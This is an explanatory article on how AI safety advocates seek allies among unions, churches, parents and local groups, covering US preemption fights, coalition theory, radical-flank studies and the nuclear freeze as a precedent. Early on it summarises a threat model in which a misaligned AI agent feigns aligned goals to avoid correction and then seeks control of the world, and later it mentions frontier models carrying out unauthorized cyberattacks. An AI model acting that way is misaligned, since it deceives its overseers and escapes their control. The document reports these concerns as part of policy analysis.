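# Coalition-building between AI safety advocates and other constituencies

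## AI safety and the groups it might ally with

AI safety advocates are people and groups whose main concern is catastrophic risk from advanced AI, including humans losing control of it. Since 2023, many have looked for allies in other constituencies. A constituency here is a group with shared interests, its own organisations and some influence over officials or voters, such as a labor union, a church or the neighbours of a planned data center. Most of these possible allies came to AI policy for their own reasons. A union that wants to protect jobs or a farmer who wants to protect a well can support a law restraining AI companies without believing that AI could end civilisation.

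### What safety advocates fear

AI companies are trying to build systems that do most mental work better than people can. Safety advocates fear that such a system could pursue goals its makers never intended, and that nobody would be able to stop it. *Big Picture AI Safety*, a write-up of interviews with 17 safety experts between March 2023 and February 2024, describes the common version of this fear. Someone builds a highly capable AI agent whose goals differ somewhat from its operator's. The agent may behave as if its goals matched, to avoid being corrected. It then tries to take control of the world, because control helps with nearly any goal. Seven of the 17 accepted this story to some degree and two rejected it. Others worried more about people misusing AI, or about a slow decay of human institutions and influence. Everyone interviewed already took the danger at least somewhat seriously,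 so the numbers reflect disagreement within the safety camp, not the views of AI researchers in general.

The fear that AI might one day escape human control altogether has since appeared in ordinary political news. In December, the Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats Set Sights on Preventing AI’s Worst Harms* (2026) linked this fear to unauthorized cyberattacks by frontier models (the most capable AI models at a given time).

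AI ethics advocates are concerned primarily with harm from AI systems already in use, such as discrimination, surveillance and exploitation. Campos and Schiff, in *The AI Extreme Risk Mitigation Philanthropic Sector*, treat them and AI safety advocates as separate communities with overlapping interests, including privacy, manipulation, lost jobs and independent audits. They add that the labels fit many individuals badly.

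### Why they need allies

Safety advocates want rules that would cost AI companies a lot of money, and competing companies have strong reasons to resist them. These rules include outside audits, duties to disclose risks and, for some advocates, a halt to the development of more powerful systems until someone can show that they are safe.

AI safety advocates have had money but few members. The foundation then called Open Philanthropy had given the field about $330 million by 2023, according to Campos and Schiff, much of it for research, training and fellowships. Campos and Schiff also describe the field's largest protest movement in 2023 as very small and made up overwhelmingly of experts. A cause without broad support has few people to call a senator or start a local club, and one that depends on a few rich donors is vulnerable if one of them is ruined, as the cryptocurrency billionaire Sam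 Bankman-Fried was in 2022.

The AI industry also began to spend on elections. Transformer's *Will AI safety become a mass movement?* reports that a network of super PACs called Leading the Future started in August 2025 with more than $100 million from backers including the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's Greg Brockman. A super PAC is a US political committee that can raise and spend unlimited sums on elections but can't give to candidates or coordinate with them. By comparison, *This is What it Means to be Pro-Human* (Hardin, 2026) puts the budget of a national advertising campaign by the Future of Life Institute, one of the larger safety organisations, at up to $8 million.

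### From officials to the public

For two decades safety advocates mostly tried to persuade experts. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which dates from 2000, and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute treated the danger mainly as a technical problem, which called for researchers more than voters. Later, advocates also tried to persuade company leaders and officials. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) describes how a January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico produced an open letter on safe and beneficial AI, which more than 8,000 people signed, and how AI experts helped write national strategies and advised the European Commission in the following years. Belfield argues that expert networks persuade best while an issue is new and uncertain, while they have access to decision-makers, and while decisions are still technocratic, all of which was true of AI. He expected this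 opportunity to shrink as the subject became more political.

Transformer credits the "inside game" of winning policies from sympathetic officials with Britain's AI Security Institute, testing requirements in the European Union's AI Act, and President Biden's executive order of October 2023, which included transparency rules. President Trump then rescinded the order, and the EU moved to weaken and delay its act. Later officials could reverse what advocates had won, with no organised public to defend it.

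AI drew wide public attention after OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In 2023, two open letters, one asking for a pause in AI development and one about the risk of extinction, introduced the safety case to people who had never heard it. Some advocates began to protest outside company offices, and in 2025 a few went on hunger strike. There was also pressure to make official discussions of AI more open. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) recall that in June 2023 they and the youth group Encode Justice wrote to Senate Majority Leader Chuck Schumer to object to off-the-record meetings on AI.

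In the essay *AI safety needs a different kind of movement*, one advocate asks at least part of the movement to go to town halls, unions and churches, and proposes concentration of power as common ground, even where people fear it for different reasons. Many safety experts doubt the idea. Interviewees in *Big Picture AI Safety* named insularity and neglect of policy as past mistakes, but also "advocating for an unhelpful pause", which is close to the opposite complaint.

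More than half of voters in the November 2026 midterms called AI and data centers a crucial or major factor in their vote for Congress, according to exit polls that Hickok and Rotenberg cite. Because the figure combines AI and data centers, it cannot show how many voters were concerned about catastrophe and how many about electricity bills.

### The constituencies

A report in the Miami Herald describes how some of the newcomers became involved. An evangelical pastor in Austin, Texas, heard that a friend's relationship with an AI companion had nearly destroyed a marriage. A musician in Boise, Idaho, discovered AI-made songs that used copyrighted music and started a local group with his wife, a school band teacher. Two Indiana farmers learned that a company would build a data center 300 yards from their home, feared it would harm the aquifer, and campaigned to unseat three county officials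 who had supported it. None of them had been politically active before, and none started from a fear of losing control of AI.

Older organisations have also become involved. Axios' *Unions bash AI as opposition grows* (2026) covers an April event at which leaders of many of the largest American unions joined Senator Bernie Sanders to attack "AI oligarchs" and demand that workers steer how AI is introduced. The AI Now Institute, a research group that works on the accountability of AI companies, promoted a joint statement against the use of AI in immigration enforcement and policing. Its endorsers work on issues including labor, climate and children's online safety.

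Politicians have started to combine these grievances. In a letter of November 19, 2026, the Office of Senator Hickenlooper (2026) listed young people losing access to entry-level jobs, families facing higher energy bills, farmers short of water, and experts' warnings of a catastrophic incident. The letter also asked the Senate's Democratic leaders to consider a ban on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems improve themselves without human involvement. The table outlines the main constituencies. Each row is a simplification, since a constituency may contain groups that disagree sharply.

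| Constituency | What it wants from AI policy | What it can offer | A demand it could share with safety advocates |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI ethics advocates | Limits on AI in policing, immigration, hiring and health care | Expertise, and records of actual harm | Independent audits |
| Labor unions | A say in how employers use AI; protection of jobs | Members, votes, money | Human decision-makers where mistakes are dangerous; protection for whistleblowers |
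| Artists and copyright holders | Consent and payment for work used in training; control over copies of a voice or face | Famous names; legal standing over copied work | Disclosure of what goes into a model |
| Parents and child-safety groups | Safe chatbots; limits on AI companions | Testimony, sympathy in both parties, legal standing over injured children | Tests before release; liability for companies |
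| Religious institutions | Protection of human dignity and the family | Moral authority; congregations, including many conservative voters | Human control over AI; no legal personhood for it |
| National security officials and analysts | Defence against cyber and biological attack; a lead over China | Technical expertise; credibility with officials | Tests for dangerous abilities; protection of models from theft |
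| Big Tech critics and civil liberties groups | Less corporate power; privacy and free speech | Lawyers, and experience of fighting large companies | Liability; limits on concentrated power |
| Open-source developers | Freedom to publish and modify models | Technical expertise | Access for outside safety researchers |
| Opponents of data centers and environmental groups | Lower bills, less water use, a local veto | Local votes; challenges to permits | Slower growth of computing power |

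Some potential allies have legal standing, which AI safety advocates cannot easily get on their own. To sue in an American federal court, a person generally has to show an actual or imminent injury of their own. An author whose book was copied or a parent whose child was injured can go to court now, whereas a catastrophe that may happen in ten years is a poor basis for a lawsuit.

The last column overstates how much the groups agree. Two groups may both ask for liability but want different laws, one covering a chatbot that encourages self-harm and the other covering a model that helps someone build a weapon. A group may also sincerely support a safety demand but give it up before its other demands when something has to be cut from a bill.

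### The safety organisations that seek allies

Six organisations do much of the outreach, with quite different methods.

- The Future of Life Institute, which dates from 2014 and has more than 35 staff in the United States and Europe, acts as a convener. It brings unions, churches and media figures from the left and the right into joint declarations.
- Encode, formerly Encode Justice, began as a youth advocacy group. It works on harms to young people as well as on laws for frontier models, so it has a foot in two camps.
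- Americans for Responsible Innovation lobbies in Washington on a wide range of AI questions, including child safety and export controls. A former Democratic congressman, Brad Carson, leads it.
- ControlAI, a group with its origins in London, briefs legislators individually and asks them to take a public position against superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people.
- PauseAI organises volunteers and protests. An organiser at its US branch told Transformer that it is a big tent, open to people with any worry about AI as long as they agree with the group's proposed solutions.
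- The Center for AI Safety combines research with advocacy. It published the one-sentence statement on extinction risk that the heads of the leading AI companies signed in 2023.

Safety advocates' first coalition partners were in the AI industry, as that last signature list reflects. Campos and Schiff compare this closeness to a friendship between environmentalists and oil executives, and it makes some critics of the industry slow to trust the advocates.

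### Who may regulate AI in the United States

American states can regulate AI through their own laws on business, consumer protection and public safety, and Congress can regulate it through its power over interstate commerce. Ropes & Gray's *Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push* (2026) reports that, in the absence of any significant federal legislation, all 50 states introduced AI bills in 2025 and 38 adopted or enacted some.

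Preemption occurs when a valid federal law overrides state laws on the same subject, under the Constitution's supremacy clause. The Center for American Progress (2025), a left-leaning think tank, distinguishes permanent preemption, which replaces state statutes with federal ones, from a moratorium, which stops states from acting for a set time and need not create a federal standard. Writers use "preemption" for both. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), the question became central to practical policymaking in 2025, when the Senate rejected a moratorium by 99 votes to 1. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) describes a later House draft from a Democrat and a Republican, which one safety group says does too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

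Like most bills, a preemption bill can rarely get through the Senate with only a simple majority. Senators may debate most bills without limit, and opponents can use that right to prevent a vote, a tactic known as the filibuster. The Congressional Research Service's *Filibusters and Cloture in the Senate* explains that to end debate, sixteen senators must file a motion and three-fifths of the whole Senate, normally 60 members, must vote for it. Opponents can usually filibuster twice, first on the motion to take up the bill and then on the bill itself. The threat of a filibuster can be enough to make a bill's sponsors accept changes they dislike.

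Certain budget bills can pass the Senate with a simple majority instead of the usual 60 votes, but they must stick to spending and taxes. The 2025 moratorium was proposed in one of these bills. The Center for American Progress thinks a new attempt would probably need 60 votes.

Mesa (2026) explains in *Chuck Schumer’s Victory Preserves Democrats’ Biggest Obstacle* that Democrats will take over the Senate in January 2027 four votes short of the 60 needed to end a filibuster. President Trump keeps his veto until January 2029, and overriding it takes two-thirds of both chambers. A federal safety law therefore needs Republican votes, which gives safety advocates a strong reason to court evangelical pastors as well as unions. The 60-vote threshold also protects state laws, because any 41 senators can hold up a bill to override them.

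### Three depths of alliance

The shallowest form of alliance is signing the same statement. In March 2026 the Future of Life Institute announced a declaration of 33 principles for "pro-human" AI, which its partners had written over several workshops and ratified in New Orleans. The supporters Hardin lists include the AFL-CIO Tech Institute (part of the main American union federation), the actors' union SAG-AFTRA, the Congress of Christian Leaders and the consumer group Public Citizen, along with individuals as far apart as Steve Bannon and Susan Rice. In the institute's polling, 83% of Americans agreed that humanity must remain in control of AI. Legislators can see from such a list that the subject crosses party lines, but signing does not commit anyone to spend money or give up another priority. The poll is also weak evidence of how people would vote, because few would oppose the principle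 it asked about.

Groups that campaign together on a bill have to agree on a text, divide the lobbying and decide which amendments they can accept. In 2024 the Center for AI Safety's political arm and Encode jointly sponsored SB 1047, a California bill on frontier models, with Economic Security California Action, a group that works on economic power. The legislature passed the bill and the governor vetoed it. Partners in such a campaign can stop working together afterwards, and they can oppose each other on the next bill.

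A lasting joint organisation has its own staff, budget and leadership, and can outlast a change of control in a legislature. Fox News' *AI risks kids workers rising faster than regulation new group warns* describes one, the Alliance for a Better Future, which grew out of earlier fights over children's online safety and planned to spend at least eight figures in a year. Brad Littlejohn of American Compass, a conservative think tank, chairs its policy council, and the Family Policy Alliance also has a seat. Its public arguments are about children and workers. A safety group that joined such an organisation would gain a conservative audience it would struggle to reach alone, but would have to bargain with the other members over how often to mention catastrophe.

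## What a broad coalition gains and what it costs

An organisation like the Alliance for a Better Future can offer safety advocates votes and credibility they lack, and it will want something in return. Researchers have studied such bargains for decades, mostly in legislatures and fights over business regulation.

### Partners, motives and slogans

The political scientist William Riker argued in *The Theory of Political Coalitions* (1962) that a coalition should be just large enough to win. In his model, the winners divide a fixed prize, so any member beyond the number needed to win reduces the others' shares without adding anything. His argument assumes that one side's gain is the other's loss, that everyone knows who supports what, and that members can compensate each other for support.

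AI legislation fits these assumptions poorly. If a law prevents a catastrophe, everyone benefits, and a larger alliance doesn't reduce anyone's share. But allies have to share lobbying time and the few concessions that legislators will make in one session. They also can't be sure who will stay loyal, so spare votes are useful. A Senate sponsor with 65 promised votes can lose five and still end a filibuster. Riker's argument is still a good reason to be wary of partners who bring nothing new. If parents' groups have already won over a senator, a union that persuades the same senator adds its own demands to the bill without adding a vote.

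In 1983 the economist Bruce Yandle described a different sort of alliance, which he called "bootleggers and Baptists". Laws in the American South that banned the sale of alcohol on Sundays pleased Baptists, who thought drinking immoral, and also bootleggers, who sold alcohol illegally and had no legal competition that day. The two groups never had to meet, and politicians could cite the Baptists' reasons in public while the bootleggers made money. Opponents of AI safety laws often cast safety advocates as the Baptists and large AI companies as the bootleggers, since a company with billions in revenue can afford audits that would ruin a small rival. Yandle's idea doesn't imply that such a law is bad, but it is a reason to read the details closely, because a partner with money at stake cares most about exemptions, thresholds and who has to pay.

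A "conflationary alliance" is a group held together by a shared word or slogan that its members understand differently. The AI researcher Andrew Critch coined the term in a 2023 essay about the word "consciousness", after finding that people who thought they were discussing the same thing meant many different things by it. Members have little reason to clear up the confusion, because it lets each of them claim the support of all the others. "Pro-human" could work like this. An evangelical may hear a defence of the soul and the family, a union member a promise about jobs, and a safety advocate a demand that people stay in control of machines. They can all support the slogan, but a bill based on it would have to define what it means.

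### What a compromise is worth

One rough way to compare a narrow bill with a broad one is to multiply each bill's chance of passing by the share of the safety benefit it keeps. As an invented example, suppose safety advocates write a bill alone that keeps the full benefit but has a 10% chance of passing. Its value is 10% × 100% = 0.10. With allies, the chance rises to 30%, but the advocates drop some safety provisions to meet the allies' demands, and only 40% of the benefit remains. The broad bill's value is 30% × 40% = 0.12, which is slightly higher. If the allies bargain harder and only 30% of the benefit remains, the value falls to 0.09, and the advocates would have done better alone.

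With these odds, the advocates break even if the broad bill keeps a third of the benefit. Their best choice depends heavily on the narrow bill's chance of passing. If that chance were only 2%, a broad bill that kept 7% of the benefit would still leave them slightly ahead.

A compromise that keeps most of a bill may not keep most of its benefit. A law that requires an audit but lets each company choose a friendly auditor may achieve almost nothing, even if most of the original text survives. A narrow bill that fails can be reintroduced the next year with more supporters, whereas legislators who pass a weak law may believe they have dealt with AI. But allies sometimes improve a bill, for example by insisting on penalties that give companies a reason to obey a disclosure rule.

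### Why wide alliances block more easily than they write

Bargaining gets harder as the number of partners grows. Suppose each member of a coalition can veto a deal, and each independently accepts a given deal with probability 0.8. The chance that all members accept is 0.8^5, or about 0.33, for five members and about 0.11 for ten. The table shows how the chance changes under different assumptions.

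| How members decide | Five members | Ten members |
|---|---|---|
| Independently, and all must accept | 0.33 | 0.11 |
| Half the time they all decide alike, otherwise independently; all must accept | 0.56 | 0.45 |
| They always decide alike | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Independently, but the coalition can go on without a fifth of its members | 0.74 | 0.68 |

Members' views may be correlated, for instance because they trust the same negotiator or worry about the same clause. This makes agreement more likely, as the second and third rows show. Opposed interests make it less likely. If five possible deals each offend a different one of five members, every member would accept four of the five deals, which is still 80%, yet no deal satisfies everyone. Similarly, a clause that restricts the release of powerful open AI models may satisfy a security analyst but lose an open-source developer, and removing it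 may do the opposite.

A coalition that can survive losing members does much better, which is another reason to recruit more members than Riker would advise. But members who leave can turn against the bill, as some public-health groups did with the American tobacco settlement proposed in 1997.

A blocking coalition avoids most of these problems because its members only have to agree to oppose a bill. Each can object to a different part of it, and nobody has to draft a replacement, since the existing law stays in force if they win. The senators who rejected the moratorium on state AI laws didn't have to agree on what the states should do next. A coalition trying to pass a law must agree on what the law says and what to give up for it, and in the Senate it must also be able to overcome a filibuster.

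### Leicht's case against a popular movement

In *Don't Build An AI Safety Movement*, the AI policy commentator Anton Leicht argues that safety advocates should not try to build a mass movement. He wrote the essay about two weeks before the September 2025 publication of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a book for general readers by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute.

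Leicht's first worry is that useful safety policy keeps changing while movements need fixed demands. A campaign built around pausing at the level of GPT-4, or around a legal threshold of 10^25 computing operations for training, would already have been unworkable when he wrote. Britain's campaign to leave the European Union united a very mixed group of people because it had a single demand, and Leicht notes that its energy didn't transfer to other causes. Road-safety campaigners can move from seatbelts to speed limits because everyone can count deaths, but nobody can see the risk of extinction fall. This objection is strong against technical demands but weaker against one such as "no superintelligence until it is safe", which doesn't depend on how companies train their models. Leicht's claim that the public has nothing to observe is also less convincing now that frontier models have carried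 out unauthorized cyberattacks.

He also expects stronger causes to capture the movement. Most people who want AI regulated do not start from the safety argument, so organisers would have to draw on anger about jobs, inequality, the environment or technology companies, and those issues could come to dominate the agenda. There are some signs of this in *Statement*, where Kleinman (2026) declared on behalf of the Future of Life Institute that the "pro-human movement" was winning after the November midterms. He criticised AI companions for children, the replacement of workers and unwanted data centers, but did not mention superintelligence or loss of control. The institute had called for immediate limits on recursive self-improvement in September, however, so it seems to have changed its message for a particular audience without dropping its main concern. Kleinman is also an advocate, and his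 reading of the election does not show how many people based their vote on AI.

Another of Leicht's objections concerns astroturfing, which means making an organised campaign look spontaneous. He thinks the moratorium failed in 2025 because senators believed that figures such as Steve Bannon and Senator Marsha Blackburn were voicing real grassroots opposition. Politicians treat 5,000 angry callers as a sample of a much larger public. If they learn that a safety funder recruited the callers, they may discount those callers, and then also people who would have called anyway. According to Leicht, senior officials in the Trump administration were already tracking how safety money reached advocates.

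He recommends narrow groups rather than a movement, with each group speaking for one constituency, such as young people, workers or artists. His model is Encode, a youth organisation that has worked on legislation on child sexual abuse material. Narrow groups have steadier demands, and a scandal in one is less likely to damage the rest. They also avoid the veto problem, since they can cooperate on one bill and not on the next.

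A charge of astroturfing could hurt narrow groups more than it would hurt a movement. Leicht values narrow groups partly because people wouldn't recognise them as safety organisations. A group of artists whose main asset is that they speak for themselves could lose its credibility if people learned that a safety funder was paying for it. Leicht's plan works best when the constituency would have organised anyway and safety money only helps it do more. The plan also leaves open who would assemble a majority for a law on catastrophic risk, because none of the narrow groups would have such a law as its main demand.

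### The case for a shared fight

Gideon Futerman, who came to the subject from the politics of solar geoengineering, made the opposite case soon after the release of GPT-4 in 2023. He argued that the harms that divide AI ethics and AI safety advocates have the same source, a few companies that can impose risks on everyone else with little oversight. People who think today's systems are unreliable text generators and people who expect superintelligence therefore face the same opponents. Both groups also want to slow or halt research, reduce hype, and increase public scrutiny of whether to build advanced AI at all.

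Futerman thinks AI ethics advocates and safety advocates can each contribute something. Ethics advocates have been better at debunking companies' claims, while some safety advocates may have sped up AI development by talking about how powerful AI would become. Safety advocates bring urgency and an interest in controlling research before a product exists. He points to coalitions that held back solar geoengineering, genetically modified crops and nuclear energy even though their members disagreed about much else.

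Most of these precedents are successes at stopping something, so they fit the arithmetic of blocking coalitions but are weaker evidence about writing laws. Allies with the same opponents may also want different remedies. Someone who mainly fears corporate power might want many companies and volunteers to have access to strong models, while someone who fears that a terrorist will use one to design a pathogen might prefer a few closely supervised developers. Futerman's argument is most convincing if the common aim is to slow the companies down, because the allies can then postpone many of their disagreements.

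Transformer's *The AI safety movement needs normies* makes a more practical case for recruiting ordinary supporters. A protest outside Anthropic's San Francisco office in March 2026 drew between a few dozen and a couple of hundred people, mostly men and nearly all white. In a 2025 poll by the research group Seismic, existential risk came last among AI concerns in every demographic group. Alex McCoy of the advocacy group Humans First told Transformer that Congress will legislate on AI regardless, and that the organised constituencies that turn up will shape the result. On this view, safety advocates have little to lose by sharing a platform, because they would not get their concerns into a bill alone.

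The Seismic poll can support either side. If extinction really is the public's lowest concern, a broad alliance may be the only way to get it discussed, but most partners will also trade it away first. In the worked example, the less advocates could win alone, the more dilution they should accept. Leicht rates their current position higher than McCoy does, because he thinks they already gain a lot from expert credibility and broad, unorganised public support. That disagreement probably explains more of the dispute than any difference over how coalitions behave.

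### Radical flanks and the attack on Sam Altman

Leicht's remaining objection is guilt by association. A movement attracts people whose words or actions embarrass its moderates, and opponents will blame all safety advocates for them. He thinks Sam Bankman-Fried's downfall already did this kind of damage. Social scientists use the term "radical flank effect" for the help or harm that a movement's most radical members bring to its moderates. Experiments on other movements give some idea of its size.

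*Radical flanks of social movements can increase support for moderate factions* (Simpson, Willer and Feinberg, 2022) reports two online experiments with 2,772 participants in total. People first read about one activist group, whose aims and tactics the researchers varied, and then about a moderate group whose description stayed the same. In the experiment on animal rights, the radical tactics included blocking traffic and throwing animal blood on delivery trucks. Average support for the moderate group was 5.01 when the other group used moderate tactics and 5.25 when it used radical ones. In the experiment on climate activism, which used a different scale, support rose from 69.31 to 73.15. Both gains were small, roughly 0.14 of a standard deviation. The moderate group seemed less radical by comparison, and participants identified with it more.

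Radical aims, as opposed to tactics, did not reliably raise support for the moderates. This matters for AI because its best-known radical groups have extreme demands but mostly peaceful methods. The experiments give little support to the hope, held by some advocates, that a call for a worldwide ban will make an audit bill look modest. Simpson and colleagues also acknowledge that their design favours a positive result, because people who read about two groups in quick succession are likely to contrast them. In real life, months may pass between a news story about a riot and a visit from a lobbyist, and by then people may no longer distinguish the two groups.

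Dasch, Bellm and colleagues (2024), in *The Radical Flank*, used invented newspaper articles about environmental protests. Among 485 British participants, support for a peaceful group averaged 3.36 out of 7 when the other group in the article was also peaceful, and 4.12 when it was violent. Among 455 Americans who read about a campaign against fracking, the figures were 3.56 and 3.83, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.156). Americans who sympathised with the cause supported the peaceful group more when a violent one was present, but the difference between this effect and the effect among other Americans was not statistically reliable.

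Evidence from outside the laboratory is mixed. Just Stop Oil, a British climate group, spent a week disrupting London's M25 motorway in November 2022. Surveys of 1,415 people before and after suggested that greater awareness of the group increased support for Friends of the Earth, a more moderate organisation. That disruption was non-violent, however, and Dasch and colleagues also cite research in which Green parties won fewer votes near sites of environmental sabotage. Radical tactics also usually reduce support for the groups that use them. The Stanford Graduate School of Business describes experiments in which even people who shared the protesters' politics supported them less after reading about blocked roads or clinic entrances.

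On April 10, 2026, someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the San Francisco home of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Police arrested a 20-year-old man outside OpenAI's headquarters, where he was allegedly trying to break in. Officers reportedly found a manifesto with the names and home addresses of other AI executives. Transformer reports that the suspect had written online about existential risk and had posted 34 messages over about two years in a public chat run by PauseAI. PauseAI condemned the attack and all violence. Within two days police also arrested two people over shots fired at Altman's house. They reportedly had no connection to him.

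PauseAI hadn't organised or endorsed the attack, but it still had to answer for someone who had used a chat anybody could join. That supports Leicht's point that it takes little to create an association. The experiments gave the moderate group its own name and description, but opponents of a real movement have a strong incentive to blur that distinction. Leicht accepts that radicals can help moderates whom the public sees as clearly separate, but he doubts that safety groups with the same funders could be seen that way.

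The public reaction was more awkward. Many people in the AI safety world condemned the violence at once, but numerous social media users with no apparent link to it joked about the attack or cheered it. A movement that seeks out people angry at AI executives will find some of these users. Transformer argues that organising gives them something better to do, and points out that decades of climate activism did not produce regular attacks on oil executives. That is plausible, but the effect of organising also depends on what leaders say. The Center for AI Safety had earlier parted with its new director of public engagement, John Sherman, after about two weeks, when clips surfaced in which he said a proper reaction to the AI race would be to burn down the labs. He later said he regretted the words. It would take surveys like those on the M25 protests, rather than social media comments, to show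 whether the attack changed public support for safety laws.

### One demand or thirty-three

On October 22, 2025, the Future of Life Institute released the Statement on Superintelligence, a one-sentence call for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is strong public support and broad scientific consensus that it will be safe and controllable. Bloomberg's *Prince Harry, Geoffrey Hinton Call for AI Superintelligence Ban* (2025) named Steve Bannon and the Duke and Duchess of Sussex among the signers. Hardin's *Prominent Scientists, Faith Leaders, Policymakers and Artists Call for a Prohibition* (2026) also lists the AI scientist Yoshua Bengio, the retired admiral Mike Mullen, the papal adviser Paolo Benanti, the evangelical leaders Johnnie Moore and Walter Kim, and five Nobel laureates. The number of signers later passed 50,000, according to the Center for AI Safety.

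Signers endorsed a prohibition, which most statements of concern don't contain. But even a one-sentence statement could be read in different ways. The AI scientist Stuart Russell, who signed it, said it was "not a ban or even a moratorium in the usual sense" but a demand for adequate safety measures. The text also didn't explain who would judge whether scientists agreed or the public had consented. The institute's president, Max Tegmark, claimed that 95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence. Hardin reports that 5% of people in the institute's poll supported the current unregulated development of AI and that 64% thought superintelligence should wait for scientific agreement on safety. The 64% figure is a much better measure of support for the statement.

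The institute's second text was the Pro-Human AI Declaration of March 2026. *Inside the secret meeting that led to the AI political resistance* (Institute for Family Studies, 2026) describes the New Orleans meeting behind it. The roughly 90 guests included conservative academics, union representatives and progressive organisers, and none knew who else was coming until they entered the room. One of the declaration's 33 principles repeats the October demand almost word for word. Others would make executives criminally liable for certain harms, require tests of whether chatbots encourage suicidal thoughts, or rule out legal personhood for AI. Some are too general to oppose, such as sharing prosperity broadly.

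The longer text attracted organisations that represent large memberships. Hardin lists the American Federation of Teachers and the Progressive Democrats of America alongside the conservative Institute for Family Studies. By early December 2026 the website of *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026) showed 908 individual signers and 313 organisations. Bannon, Bengio, Moore and Kim had signed both texts, so the main gain over the October text was institutional support.

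Signers of the document from New Orleans, the Future of Life Institute's *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* (2026), committed themselves to less, however. They only "agree with the spirit" of its principles, and the institute alone signs the preamble. The AFL-CIO Tech Institute attached its own statement, which affirms the five headings and adds eight demands, including stronger collective bargaining and copyright protection. A senator could not safely assume from its signature that it would campaign for a ban on superintelligence. Mustafa Suleyman also signed, four months after announcing a team at Microsoft to pursue what he calls "humanist superintelligence". The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) noted that the safety movement's new allies don't necessarily share its most extreme fears.

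Polling published with *The Pro-Human AI Declaration* found that 89% of Kamala Harris voters and 73% of Trump voters preferred human control with strong oversight to fast, lightly regulated development. Legislators can conclude that neither party's voters are hostile to regulation. Voters did not have to choose between the declaration's 33 principles, though, as a lawmaking coalition would.

Allies have since adapted the declaration. The campaign group Ekō is collecting a million signatures for it through its *Pro Human Declaration* petition, which opens with an attack on "tech billionaires like Elon Musk and Sam Altman". That message may work well with Ekō's supporters, but it is harder to take to a Republican senator. Congress has not enacted the prohibition that the declaration and the petition both request.

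A more permanent alliance followed on September 15, 2026, when Project Liberty, an organisation founded by the businessman Frank McCourt, announced the Pro-Human AI Coalition in *50+ Leading Organizations Launch Coalition for Pro-Human AI* (2026). The coalition has its own chief executive and works on policy, technical design, cooperation among countries other than the United States and China, public messaging, and markets for safer products. Its members include Americans for Responsible Innovation and the Atlantic Council, a foreign policy think tank. The steering committee consists of the Future of Life Institute, Project Liberty, the AI research institute Mila, the philanthropic Omidyar Network and Ergo Impact. None of the five is a union, a church or a parents' group, so the constituencies with the most voters have no formal seat on the committee that sets the coalition's direction.

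## Lessons from the nuclear freeze, tobacco control and the 2009 climate bill

Supporters of the 2009 American climate bill relied heavily on companies and professional advocates, and later argued about whether that was why it failed. The nuclear freeze campaign of the early 1980s, by contrast, recruited churches, unions and town councils. Tobacco control advocates had a major opportunity in 1997, but then split over whether to accept a deal with the industry.

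### The nuclear freeze

In 1979 Randall Forsberg, a military researcher, wanted a goal that America's scattered peace groups could share. She considered a freeze on nuclear weapons and an end to military intervention abroad, but had dropped the second by December, when she addressed a national meeting of anti-nuclear activists. According to Wittner's *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact*, the main groups there already wanted the United States to unilaterally stop making and deploying nuclear weapons. Forsberg told them that most Americans would agree if the Soviet Union had to stop too. Her *Call to Halt the Nuclear Arms Race*, published in April 1980, asked both governments to stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons. She explained in Time's *Thinking About The Unthinkable* that the goal had to be "simple, effective and bilateral".

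Forsberg and a colleague planned to win over peace groups first, then large interest groups and the general public, and to enter electoral politics last. Supporters in western Massachusetts moved sooner, putting a freeze on the ballot in November 1980 and winning in 59 of the 62 towns that voted. The organisers wanted the campaign to look mainstream, so they turned down offers from East Coast peace groups and chose St. Louis for their headquarters.

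Activists took the same short resolution to organisations they already belonged to, and to town meetings, city councils and state legislatures. Each body could adopt it without joining an organisation or taking a position on other defence questions. By late 1983, Wittner reports, every major American religious body except the fundamentalist denominations had endorsed the freeze, along with the American Nurses Association, 25 national unions, the AFL-CIO and more than 370 city councils. Many of the endorsers had never taken a position on national defence. Physicians for Social Responsibility campaigned alongside them on the dangers of nuclear war.

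In March 1982, 159 of 180 Vermont town meetings backed the freeze. On June 12 nearly a million people rallied for it in New York, the largest political demonstration in American history up to that time. That autumn the freeze won in nine of the ten states that voted on it and in all but three of the localities. These votes did not bind the federal government. New Jersey's measure, which Macmillan's *The Nuclear Freeze Movement* reprints, asked voters whether they supported a mutual freeze. In 1983 polls, an average of 72% favoured the freeze and 20% opposed it.

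The Reagan administration campaigned against the freeze. Robert McFarlane, later the president's national security adviser, ran a group of officials from the Pentagon, the CIA and other agencies who spoke against it in public. Reagan said that foreign agents had helped to start the freeze campaign, although the FBI had found no evidence that the Soviet Union directed it. In May 1983 the House passed a freeze resolution by 278 votes to 149, but later that month it also voted to release money for the new MX missile. The Republican-majority Senate rejected the freeze. Democrats included a freeze in their 1984 platform, but Reagan won re-election and never negotiated one. Press coverage had already dropped, and in 1987 the campaign merged with an older group to form what became Peace Action.

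Wittner thinks the campaign succeeded anyway, by pushing Reagan towards arms control. In April 1982, soon after senators announced a freeze resolution, Reagan began saying publicly that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought." In the autumn of 1983 he told his secretary of state that if arms control remained an issue, perhaps he should propose eliminating all nuclear weapons. McFarlane later recalled that officials had worried about getting their weapons programme through Congress and about the 1984 election. Wittner adds that Mikhail Gorbachev, who took power in 1985, often met Western peace activists and followed their advice on several decisions.

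Other historians give more credit to Reagan's long-standing dislike of nuclear weapons, his military build-up, or Gorbachev. In November 1981, after large European protests but before the freeze reached Congress, Reagan offered to cancel new American medium-range missiles in Europe if the Soviet Union dismantled its own. The big treaties came when the American campaign was already shrinking. McFarlane's recollections are good evidence that officials felt pressure from the campaign, but they can't show that Reagan would have refused to deal with Gorbachev without it.

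### The tobacco settlement and the McCain bill

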